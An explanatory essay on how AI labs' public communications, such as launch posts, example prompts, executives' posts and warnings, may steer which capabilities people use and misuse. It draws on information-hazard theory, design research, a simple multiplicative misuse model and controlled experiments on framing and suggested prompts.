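# How AI labs' public communications shape which capabilities people use and misuse

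## Labs' public messages and the claims made about their effect

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that build large AI models and offer them to the public. Their public communications include everything the companies and their leaders say publicly about a model, including launch posts, demonstrations, example prompts, button labels, advertisements, executives' social media posts, safety reports and warnings. Steering is a change in what users try that would not have happened without such a message. Labs plainly hope to steer people toward helpful or profitable uses. It is harder to tell whether they also steer people toward harmful ones.

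### How users find out what a model can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose models as systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or operating a computer, instead of specialising in one function. New chatbot users see little more than an empty text box, and have to learn what to type from the lab, the press, other users or trial and error.

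AI labs do not have a complete list of their models' uses. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that because people can type anything into such a model, entire areas of competence may stay unknown until someone supplies the right input. They gave the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-3. Players found inputs that got the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) mentions that users also discovered chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, earlier than the developers did.

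Experience with an older model is also a poor guide to a newer one. In results that Ganguli and colleagues collected, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. A user who had given up on doing sums with a small model had little reason to try again with a larger one unless someone told them it was better at addition.

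OpenAI now treats unused AI capability as an economic policy problem. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and how ordinary people use them. Among subscribers on the same paid plan, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user. Among active users on OpenAI's business plan, 19% had never used data analysis and 12% had never used search.

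If people don't use these features because nobody has told them, messages from a lab should have a large effect. But the analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), suspects that many people can't think of anything to do with the product on an average day, in which case more messages would change little. OpenAI's figures are consistent with both explanations, because a person who only has simple questions also uses little reasoning. OpenAI also has an interest in the first explanation. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* noted that heavier use would primarily benefit the company.

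Surveys suggest that most people teach themselves to use AI. In an American Foundation for the Blind survey, 92% of participants said they had learned by playing with it on their own. Jobs for the Future's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026), a survey of more than 3,000 Americans, found that people most often looked for information about AI on social media (31%), in news articles (27%) and from friends and family (21%). The labs could still influence these people, since executives post on social media, reporters write about launches, and a person who experiments alone may well start with an example the company put on the screen.

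Still, people also use AI products in ways that no advertisement suggested. *Digital Companionship* (2025) recruited highly engaged users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets for productivity, and of Replika, which its maker markets primarily for companionship. It found that some users of each product used it for companionship. Because the sample consisted of enthusiasts, the study could not estimate how common this is, but the finding is enough to reject the idea that marketing alone determines use.

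### The channels

Launch posts and demonstrations are the most familiar channel. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot where users can connect medical records and wellness apps (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X*, 2026). Readers of the announcement learned that OpenAI considered medical records suitable to share with a chatbot.

Example prompts and button labels reach people who never read announcements. xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, has a "spicy mode" for adult content (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*), and users can learn that the option exists from the label alone. On-screen suggestions can also show people harmless tasks they didn't know a tool could do. When Microsoft researchers tested a tool that offers users options for refining a request, one participant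 said that it had produced "things that I would maybe assume the system couldn't handle".

Advertisements and promotional offers usually promote particular uses of a product. In September 2025, the AI search company Perplexity gave students free access to its $200 browser, Comet, as a study aid that would help them "find answers faster than ever before", as Roytburg reported in *Perplexity’s 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI* (2025). Customer stories also promote particular uses. OpenAI's paper on the overhang profiles a Belgian cancer patient who used ChatGPT to interpret his lab results and understand his treatment options.

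Executives' posts can reach a very large audience at no cost. In October 2024 Elon Musk, who owns X and runs xAI, invited users to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to xAI's chatbot, Grok. The post drew at least 41 million views, according to Georgetown Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Faces Risks Over Unlicensed Medical and Legal Claims*.

Safety reports and warnings are also public communications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 multiple developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A developer that gives this reason for its safeguards also tells the public what the model might be able to do.

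### Invitations, assurances and warnings

A message that invites a use may bring in people who had not thought of it or had not bothered. A message that overstates safety can do harm even if it brings in nobody new. Musk's 2024 post both invited a use and overstated safety. It asked for scans and called Grok "already quite accurate", though it added that this was "still early stage". In January 2026 he reposted the invitation with the words "Try it!" International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Urges Everyone to 'Try' Grok, Claiming it Can Match Doctors* (2026) reported that he also insisted he had "not seen it be wrong yet".

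Some physicians who answered Musk's posts said Grok had mistaken a textbook case of tuberculosis for a herniated disk or spinal stenosis, and Rogelberg lists other equally serious errors. Musk had some basis for his confidence. Rogelberg also cites a May 2025 study of 35,711 slices of brain MRI, in which Grok did better than two rival chatbots at determining whether disease was present. But doing better than other chatbots is far from being able to replace a radiologist. If a patient who would have uploaded her scan anyway decides to skip her follow-up appointment after reading the post, she is worse off even though the number of uploads is the same. Measuring steering only by counting uses would miss this harm.

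Of the labs' public messages, warnings have the least predictable effects. A few weeks after Perplexity's student offer, a developer posted a 16-second clip in which Comet completed what appeared to be a 45-minute assignment on the course platform Coursera. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, replied, "Absolutely don't do this." A student who saw the exchange learned that the company disapproved and that the trick worked. Only evidence can settle which lesson influences behaviour more. The second carries what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

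### What counts as misuse

Misuse is use that harms others or breaks the provider's rules or the law, whether or not the user intends harm. This definition is easy to apply to fraud but difficult to apply to two of the most common uses of chatbots.

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "academic dishonesty", and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". Whether a student who hands in a model's work as her own breaks either rule depends on what her school allows. In the Jobs for the Future survey, 31% of learners said that their institution fully permits and encourages AI tools, up from 10% a year earlier, while 11% reported a complete ban and 13% did not know the policy. The same request can therefore be misuse in one classroom and ordinary homework in another, and the lab usually cannot tell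 which.

Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reported that an earlier version of OpenAI's terms barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, unless a licensed professional took part. A strict reader could have applied that to a patient who relies on a model's reading of his own scan. OpenAI now directs the rule at people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, so it doesn't cover the patient. Anthropic lists interpreting a person's test results among its high-risk uses. It requires a qualified person to review the interpretation before anyone delivers it as advice to an individual who might rely on it, which clearly covers a clinic or the maker of a health app.

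Under OpenAI's present rules, the patient is not misusing anything, since he breaks no rule by asking and endangers only himself. He may still come to serious harm, so a message can cause harm without causing misuse. OpenAI's change of wording also makes misuse harder to track over time. A researcher who counts rule-breaking across the two versions of the rules could record a fall in misuse while patients behave as they did before.

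### Four claims about what a message did

People who say a lab's message "had an effect" may mean any of four things, and they often present proof of one as proof of another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The message raised total use | Counts of users or requests before and after, set against similar people who did not get the message |
| The message changed the mix of uses | A representative sample of requests, sorted by type, with numbers as well as percentages |
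| The message raised misuse | Counts of misuse under one fixed definition, with the same kind of comparison |
| The message raised total harm | Counts across all the tools people could have used, and some measure of how bad each case was |

Public discussion is the easiest thing to count, but it is a weak stand-in for use. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) followed what members of online creative communities wrote about AI. OpenAI built its image generator DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT in October 2023. Posts in one category, community engagement, rose from 161 in September to 358 in November, then fell to 190 in December. An analyst would have reported that the launch more than doubled interest if the count ended in November, but raised it by less than a fifth if the count ended in December.

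Figures on the mix of uses should include raw numbers as well as percentages. In the same research, posts about community engagement grew from 19 to 106 between April and October 2022, but their share of all posts fell from 26.4% to 6.4% because other topics grew faster. Similarly, a lab could truthfully announce that abusive requests make up a smaller share of its traffic in a year when their number has multiplied.

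*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total. The share of messages involving multimedia rose from 2% to just over 7% in a year, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image generation, according to Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. These figures cannot separate the effect of OpenAI's publicity from the effect of the new tool.

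Comparable figures for misuse are scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls harms such as scams and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, but finds that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. A documented case proves that somebody misused a model, but not that misuse rose, because nobody knows how many cases there were before.

### What would have happened anyway

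Each of the four claims depends on what the same people would have done over the same period if the lab had kept quiet. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have to estimate it from a comparison, which press accounts tend to leave out.

Users uploaded medical scans to Grok after Musk asked for them, and the Deccan Herald attributed the uploads to his request. This is quite plausible, but the evidence consists of a count of views and a set of replies, and the people who reply to such a request are mostly going to be those who have a scan and an opinion to share. The newspaper noted that people can also submit medical images to Google's Gemini and to ChatGPT, whose makers had made no similar public request. Without Musk's post, some of the people who used Grok would presumably have used one of those instead, or tried Grok later. To estimate how many, a researcher would want daily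 counts of scans uploaded to Grok and its rivals before and after the post.

Even a sharp rise in use after a message may have another cause. A confound is something else that changed at the same time and could explain the rise. Launch posts nearly always have one, because labs publish them on the day the feature appears. In the dispute over Grok's image editing, requests surged at about the time the chatbot apparently began to grant many more of them. Users can also influence what labs promote. OpenAI says it was shocked by the creative ways people found to apply ChatGPT, and a company that notices a popular use has good reason to promote it. In the week that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it reported that 40 million people were already seeking health information from ChatGPT. If that number grows, some of the growth would have happened without the announcement.

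The best way to measure a message's effect is an experiment that shows it to some people, chosen at random, and withholds it from others. Without such an experiment, a message about an old feature is more informative than a launch. Musk's "Try it!" message of 3 January 2026 comes close, since it accompanied a video from the previous June about something Grok had offered for more than a year. If uploads to Grok jumped over the next few days and uploads to ChatGPT did not, that would be fair evidence that the message steered users. The comparison works only for those few days, because ChatGPT Health came out within about a week and ChatGPT was then no longer an undisturbed baseline.

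Claims about total harm are the hardest to support because misuse can move from one tool to another without changing the total, which is called displacement. People who want to make fake intimate images of others already have specialised software. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in the simulated undressing of women. In a hypothetical case, if a lab promotes an image tool and users make 1,000 more abusive images with it in a week while the older apps produce 700 fewer, the net increase is 300. The lab's own logs would include the extra 1,000 images but not the decrease in the older apps. The net increase would be zero if every user had switched from an older app, and close to 1,000 if most had never used one. The harm per image can also change. If the new tool publishes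 its images on a social network and the old apps did not, victims may be worse off even when the number of images stays the same.

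## Why a message about a capability might change its use

A launch post doesn't make a model more capable, so it can only change how people use the model by changing what they know about it, what they think is acceptable, or how much work a first attempt takes. The main ideas about how this might happen are older than ChatGPT, and the people who proposed them were mostly thinking about weapons, household equipment and computer screens.

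### Searching for a way to do harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and has to work out which is most likely to achieve his goals. Anyone who points him to a few especially potent ones saves him much of that work, even if all of them were already in print. Bostrom calls this risk an attention hazard. "This was already public" is a weak defence of a message, because a fact can be in a technical paper for years without reaching the people who would misuse it.

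In Bostrom's example, a country concentrates its public discussion of defence on viral attacks, and an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The better the defenders are at finding their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary.

An idea hazard arises when a general idea creates a risk even without detailed instructions. Showing that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can be enough to help others repeat it. An evocation hazard comes from how content is presented, because a vivid description can trigger psychological processes that a dry account does not. Suppose a lab's safety report and its launch video both cover a feature for editing photographs of people. The report lists the feature in a table, while the video shows someone using it and laughing at the result. Both audiences learn the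 same fact, but by Bostrom's reasoning the video carries more risk.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to estimate how common they are. The research group Convergence Analysis adds that an information hazard can exist even if no harm ever follows. Calling a launch post an attention hazard therefore doesn't show that it had an effect, though it is a reason to measure whether it did. The definition also leaves out false information. If an executive wrongly says that a tool will do something forbidden, people may still try it, even though they will fail.

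Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a public row over whether scientists should have released a finding publicises the finding, and that bad actors can learn from the row which approaches experts consider dangerous.

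Secrecy can also hold back defenders. In 2013 researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they took to be a new botulinum toxin, because they believed no antitoxin existed for it. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins.

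Defenders gain more from openness when they can act on the information. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) contrast software flaws, which a company can often fix within weeks, with a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software patch can change. They conclude that publicity probably improves security less in AI than in software. A lab that finds a harmful use of its model may do better to fix the safeguard quietly than to announce that it is withdrawing the feature, unless potential victims need to know.

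### Scripts and visible cues

Bostrom's adversary has a goal and is looking for a way to achieve it. Most people who open a chatbot have no such plan, so research on design describes their situation better.

In a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), edited by Bijker and Law, the sociologist Madeleine Akrich argued that designers build their assumptions about future users' skills, motives and tastes into an object. She called the result a script. She studied a solar lighting kit that French designers had made for poorer countries. To make it foolproof, they gave it wires of fixed length, nonstandard plugs and sealed batteries. Akrich found that users in Africa had trouble fitting the kit to their rooms and could not buy replacement parts locally. The contractor also forbade them to call a local electrician, so the kit worked only for a docile user.

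A chatbot's text box restricts users very little, since it accepts any sentence. Akrich's account also covers the notices, contracts and advice that accompany an object, and these presumably have more influence on use when the object itself restricts so little. They still don't fully determine use, because users can reject the role a designer intends for them, as AI Dungeon players did when they got a fantasy game to discuss other subjects.

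Designers also use the term "affordance". The psychologist J. J. Gibson coined it for any action that an object makes possible for someone, whether or not that person notices it. The design researcher Don Norman brought the term into design, and explained in *Affordances and Design* that designers should care mostly about perceived affordances, the actions a user believes are possible. A person can click on every pixel of a screen, but needs a reason to think that clicking in one place will do something useful. Similarly, a person can ask a chatbot for almost anything, but will think of only a small part of what they could ask for.

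Norman recommends words and labels as one way to show new users what they can do, but he warns that single-word labels fail for most people. A label such as "spicy" may also be a problem because it shows users that the maker permits something but not where the limit is, and the obvious way to find the limit is to test it.

In *Signifiers, not affordances* (2008), Norman shifted his focus to "signifiers", meaning any cue that people can perceive and interpret, deliberate or not. A traveller who runs onto an empty platform infers that the train has gone, even though nobody intended the empty platform as a signal. People also learn how to behave from trails that others leave, such as a worn path across a field. For users of AI, these trails include screenshots, shared images and complaints about refusals. A lab controls its own announcements but very few of these trails. It also cannot choose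 what users infer from a demonstration, so its good intentions are poor evidence of what they learned.

### A simple model

The effect of a message on misuse also depends on what else stands between a user and a harmful result. A simple way to express this is:

expected misuse = users × share aware × share of those willing to try × share who succeed

The second share is a share of the people who know about the use, and the third is a share of those who try it. All the figures below are invented. Suppose that a model has 10 million users and that 2% of them, or 200,000 people, know it can do some harmful thing. If 1% of those people are willing to try it, there are 2,000 attempts, and if half of those succeed, there are 1,000 cases.

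| Situation (invented figures) | Aware | Willing | Succeed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message, weak safeguards | 2% | 1% | 50% | 1,000 |
| A message spreads awareness | 40% | 1% | 50% | 20,000 |
| The message also doubles willingness | 40% | 2% | 50% | 40,000 |
| A message spreads awareness, strong safeguards | 40% | 1% | 5% | 2,000 |
| No message, strong safeguards | 2% | 1% | 5% | 100 |

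Because the factors multiply, the same rise in awareness adds 19,000 cases when the safeguards are weak and 1,900 when they are strong. The danger of a message therefore depends on which safeguards are in place. The effect of stronger safeguards on total misuse likewise depends on how awareness changes. If a lab strengthens its safeguards and publicises the capability at the same time, cases rise from 1,000 to 2,000, even though the new safeguards stop 95% of attempts.

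Researchers who model AI risks use the same kind of formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success for each type of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. It models nine kinds of attack and finds that no single factor was the main source of the added risk from AI.

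Neither model includes publicity. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers from an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks, and they calculate the added risk as if every attacker in the scenario already made full use of AI. This is a sensible way to estimate how bad things could get, but it effectively assumes that every attacker already knows what AI can do, so a message about a capability couldn't change the result. Anterola and colleagues adjust for how a lab releases its AI model, for example only to trusted customers or as a file that anyone can download. That adjustment accounts for who can access the AI model, but not for how many people have heard what it can do.

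The effect of publicity would be hard to estimate reliably, because a message would change the number of people who try, which is among the things experts find hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one type of attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, though some of this gap is to be expected because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

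### Where the factors move together

The multiplication is valid even if the factors are related, as long as each share describes only the people who got past the previous step. Anterola and colleagues make the same point about the stages of a cyberattack. Changing one number while holding the others fixed, as in the table, is a mistake.

Willingness is the number most likely to change. Many of the 2% who knew of an obscure harmful use before the lab mentioned it had probably gone looking for it, unlike the 38% who learned of it from the launch post. If only 0.1% of the newly aware are willing to try, the message adds 3,800 attempts to the earlier 2,000. If half of all attempts succeed, the number of cases nearly triples to 2,900, far fewer than the 20,000 there would be if the newly aware were as willing as the earlier group.

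The success rate could rise or fall. Newcomers are likely to be less skilled and to fail more often. But if the message contains an example that works, it raises both awareness and the success rate. Safeguards can also reduce willingness, because some people give up after one refusal. Others rephrase the request twenty times, and a model of use that counts people instead of attempts leaves out those repeated tries.

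Misuse can also make more people aware of a capability. When people post abusive images in public, everyone who sees them learns that the tool can make them, so misuse can keep growing after the original message has stopped circulating. Publicity also attracts journalists and complaints, which may push the lab to tighten its safeguards within days. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model, which leaves out correlation between the stages of an attack and uses the same probabilities for skilled and unskilled attackers.

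### Awareness, permission and copying

A message can raise misuse through three mechanisms, and each should leave a different trace in a lab's usage records.

An awareness effect occurs when people try a use because they learned from the message that it was possible. Research on advertising suggests how to detect one. Ackerberg (2001) argued in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* that advertisements that inform should mainly affect people who have never tried a brand, while advertisements that build an image should affect existing customers too. Using data on purchases of a new yogurt brand, he found that the advertisements mostly affected people who had not tried it, and concluded that they worked mainly by informing.

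By the same reasoning, an awareness effect in AI should be largest among people who had never tried the use in question and close to zero among those already doing it the week before the announcement. A big launch brings in many new users, who do everything for the first time whatever the announcement said, so people who had held accounts for months without trying the feature would make a better test.

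A permission effect occurs when people who already knew of a use try it because the message makes it seem acceptable. The closest idea in Bostrom's typology is the norm hazard. Some social norms survive only because people expect each other to follow them, and true information can upset those expectations. For example, people benefit from being honest where corruption is rare, but someone who learns that everyone else is cheating may decide that honesty puts him at a disadvantage. Similarly, a user who sees the head of an AI company share an edited picture of a stranger may decide that this is normal, or at least that he will not lose his account for doing it.

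If a message changes use by making people feel that a use is permitted, use should rise among people who already knew about the capability. The effect should depend on who is speaking, and use should fall if the speaker condemns it. If the message instead works by raising awareness, a condemnation would still increase use, since it informs newcomers just as well as an endorsement does. Public condemnations are therefore especially useful for telling the two effects apart. To judge the effect of the Perplexity chief executive's rebuke, for example, an analyst would have to count students who already used the browser for coursework separately from those who had not thought of it.

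The reversal is a prediction, not an established finding. It could fail even if permission effects are real, because users may think the speaker is insincere. Forbidding something may also make some people want to do it more, as it apparently did with the buyers of *Spycatcher*.

A copyable example is a prompt or demonstration that a user can repeat with little change. Bostrom uses the term "template hazard" for the risk of supplying a pattern to imitate. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an extreme version, the "script kiddie" case, in which the published material, such as ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw, is so complete that a person needs almost no skill to use it. A prompt that works as printed requires even less from the user.

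Users who copy a lab's example should send nearly identical prompts. If a lab demonstrates an image generator by asking for a red bicycle outside a bakery in the snow, and thousands of requests the next day mention a bicycle, a bakery and snow, users almost certainly got them from the demonstration. A general rise in requests for street scenes would be much weaker evidence. But if the example is a button on the screen, everyone who clicks it sends the same text, including people who only wanted to see what the button did. Users also copy from one another, so a popular prompt may have started on a forum and not with the lab. And when a user takes the idea but rewrites the prompt, the text doesn't show that it was copied.

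A single post can both tell people about a capability and endorse its use, as Musk's did when he invited people to upload medical scans for Grok to read. Usage records alone may not be enough to separate these two effects, which is a good reason to run controlled experiments, including priming experiments, that change one element of a message at a time.

### Determined actors

One objection is that people set on doing harm will search for the means themselves, so a lab's message makes no difference. In the model's terms, awareness among these people is already close to 100%, so an announcement can't raise it much.

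The risk of publicising a capability depends on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues argue that when the threat comes from a few highly sophisticated actors, scientists can share easily discovered information widely, because those actors either have it already or will soon find it. When the threat comes from many unsophisticated actors, publicising even an easily discovered insight can be risky, since many of them would never have reached it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise expect publication to most help wrongdoers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but couldn't discover it. They object to arguments that consider only the most capable wrongdoers. With a chatbot, applying the knowledge may only require typing a sentence, so the zone includes a great many people.

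The objection is strongest for state espionage and professional cybercrime. Groups that break into computers for a living have good reason to test each new model on release, so a launch post might save them only a few days. Fraud is a mixed case, because an organised ring will probably know what the tools can do and a lone opportunist may not.

The objection mostly fails for abusive image editing and cheating on coursework, because many of the people involved were not searching for anything. A teenager may never have thought of altering a classmate's photograph until he saw the feature, so the message gives him the motive as well as the means. Bostrom's catalogue includes temptation hazards, which he illustrates with a recovering alcoholic who already knows that wine exists but is tempted by a vivid account of a fine one.

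Biological weapons are harder to classify. Very few people want to make one, and other parts of the work are harder than learning that a model might help. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle in which each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are missing. But one success could do so much harm that even a few more attempts would matter. People determined to attack also have to choose a method, and others can influence that choice. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological weapons programme. Bostrom's search argument describes this situation, in which someone is set on attacking but may not have settled on a method.

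A lab might also argue that if it had not shown off a capability, a journalist or a rival would have done so within days. Researchers often defend risky publications this way. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should disregard this point and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable rule for setting policy, since otherwise every lab could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But it should not be used to measure steering, which by definition depends on what would have happened without the message. If a newspaper would have publicised the same feature a day later, the lab's post may have changed what people did for only about a day, though the lab could still have had good reason not to publish it.

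## Controlled experiments on names, framing and examples

Most randomised experiments on how to present AI measure what people believe about a chatbot. Fewer measure what people ask it to do.

### Suggested prompts

OpenAI helped run the experiment that comes closest to testing a lab's example prompts. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed 981 people who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly gave some people a personal prompt each day and others a non-personal one, such as a request for help explaining to a child why leaves change colour. The rest chose their own topics.

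Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people given personal prompts, 9.6% among those who chose their own topics, and almost none among those given non-personal prompts. But much of this difference comes from participants following instructions, whereas users can ignore a suggestion on a home screen. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), an earlier paper on the same trial, reprints instructions that asked people to start by repeating the prompt to the chatbot.

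People's preferences after the trial are more informative, because nobody told them what to answer. The researchers asked participants before and after the trial whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal prompts | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
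| Non-personal prompts | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

The personal prompts seem to have had a large effect compared with the non-personal ones. But they added only about two points compared with letting people choose their own topics, which is closer to how people use a chatbot when a lab doesn't steer them. The non-personal prompts made more difference, apparently because they kept people away from subjects they would otherwise have drifted into. The share willing to choose a human for conversations about those subjects fell by 10.3 points with personal prompts and 5.4 points with free choice, so the personal prompts may have mattered more on this measure. These are stated preferences from the most diligent of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

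Trying AI for a purpose once can also affect whether people want to use it that way again. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. If this preference lasts, a message that persuades someone to try a use once could keep influencing them long after they have forgotten the message. But participants answered immediately after the conversation, so the experiments didn't measure how long the preference lasted.

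Evidence on optional suggestions is more limited. In *PromptHelper* (2026), 32 people did writing tasks with and without a tool that suggested follow-up prompts. They felt that they explored more with the tool and found the work no harder, but this doesn't show whether they made more new kinds of request.

*MetaCues* (2026) measured behaviour and found no clear effect. Its on-screen cues, meant to make people think more critically while searching with AI, did not significantly change how long they searched, how many words they typed per query or how many sources they opened. People who saw the cues sent more queries about one of the two topics, but chance could explain the difference. The number of queries varied so much from person to person that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

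### Advice about what AI is good for

In the largest of these experiments, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and accountants. They told a random subset how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their own job tasks. The information changed what these workers believed, and the change lasted at least two weeks. But it had little effect on whether they intended to use ChatGPT, and none on whether they used it over those two weeks.

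The workers' own explanations suggest why. Among those who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but did not plan to use it, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted it. Nearly all the workers had already heard of ChatGPT, so the message could not have made them aware of it, and it didn't change their employers' rules. The Danish result shows that researchers can't infer a change in use from a change in beliefs, and Humlum and Vestergaard note that experiments that provide information often fail to change behaviour. The result doesn't show that launch posts have no effect, because someone at home who sees a post about editing photographs has no employer to stop her and probably needs no training.

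An experiment with concrete examples had a very different result. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 high-growth startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them received access to leading models, credits to use them, and technical training. A random group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The firms given case studies found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy.

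These case studies resemble the customer stories that labs publish, and they seem to have worked even though every firm already had the tools, possibly because the startups learned of new uses, while the Danish workers learned only how much time they could save on tasks they already did. But founders can also act on an idea without asking permission, and these founders had joined a ten-week programme to improve their businesses. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give both kinds of message to similar people.

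Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, and misuse may be just as uneven. If a message leads a few people to make hundreds of abusive requests each, an average across all users would not reveal that pattern, so researchers should count both the people who make such requests and the requests themselves.

Permission from an authority may matter more than information about benefits. In a survey reported by The Decoder, 64% of workers had used AI chatbots at work, compared with 83% in companies that actively supported their use. This was not an experiment, though, and supportive companies may simply employ keener users. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey experiment by Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson with 514 students in Norway, in which women were more sensitive than men to bans on ChatGPT. Bans can therefore affect some groups more than others, and an overall average would again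 hide the difference.

### Descriptions of the system

Labs also describe chatbots as companions, experts or tools. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told people that a chatbot for mental health support had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. According to MIT News, 310 people took part, and each talked to the chatbot for about 30 minutes. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but people who thought it cared about them found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

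Zewe reported in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that the statements also affected what people wrote. In an interview for ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn described a feedback loop in which the user's belief and the AI's replies reinforced each other. Presumably a person who expects sympathy writes more openly and gets a more sympathetic answer, which seems to confirm what they were told about the AI. He also said that the positive and neutral statements strongly directed people's beliefs, which suggests it may be easier to reassure users than to make them suspicious.

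In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot presented itself either as a stranger that would forget the conversation or as a companion that would remember it. People felt more comfortable telling the stranger about their emotions if the chatbot asked about emotions in the first session, but there was no difference if it asked for facts first. A lab that tested a description on one task could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

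A description can also make people think they are performing better when they are not. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that an AI was adjusting the difficulty of word puzzles based on their webcam video. They rated their own performance more highly than people who expected no help, but their error rate was not significantly different. If a lab exaggerates a medical or legal feature, users may likewise feel better informed without making fewer mistakes.

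Negative descriptions of an AI system may not lower people's expectations of it. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 66 people identify letters that flashed on a screen. The researchers told one group that an AI system had improved earlier users' performance, and the other that it had made performance worse and was unreliable and risky. The system did not exist, but both groups expected to do better when it was supposedly switched on, and the wording made no detectable difference to their expectations. An online study with 95 people confirmed the result.

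With about 32 people in each group, the first study could reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more. Even so, the two studies give reason to doubt that a short caveat has much effect. When Musk invited people to upload medical scans to Grok, for example, readers may have paid little attention to the words "still early stage". Excessive expectations can also be dangerous. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Villa and colleagues in which people who expected a lot from a sham AI system made riskier decisions.

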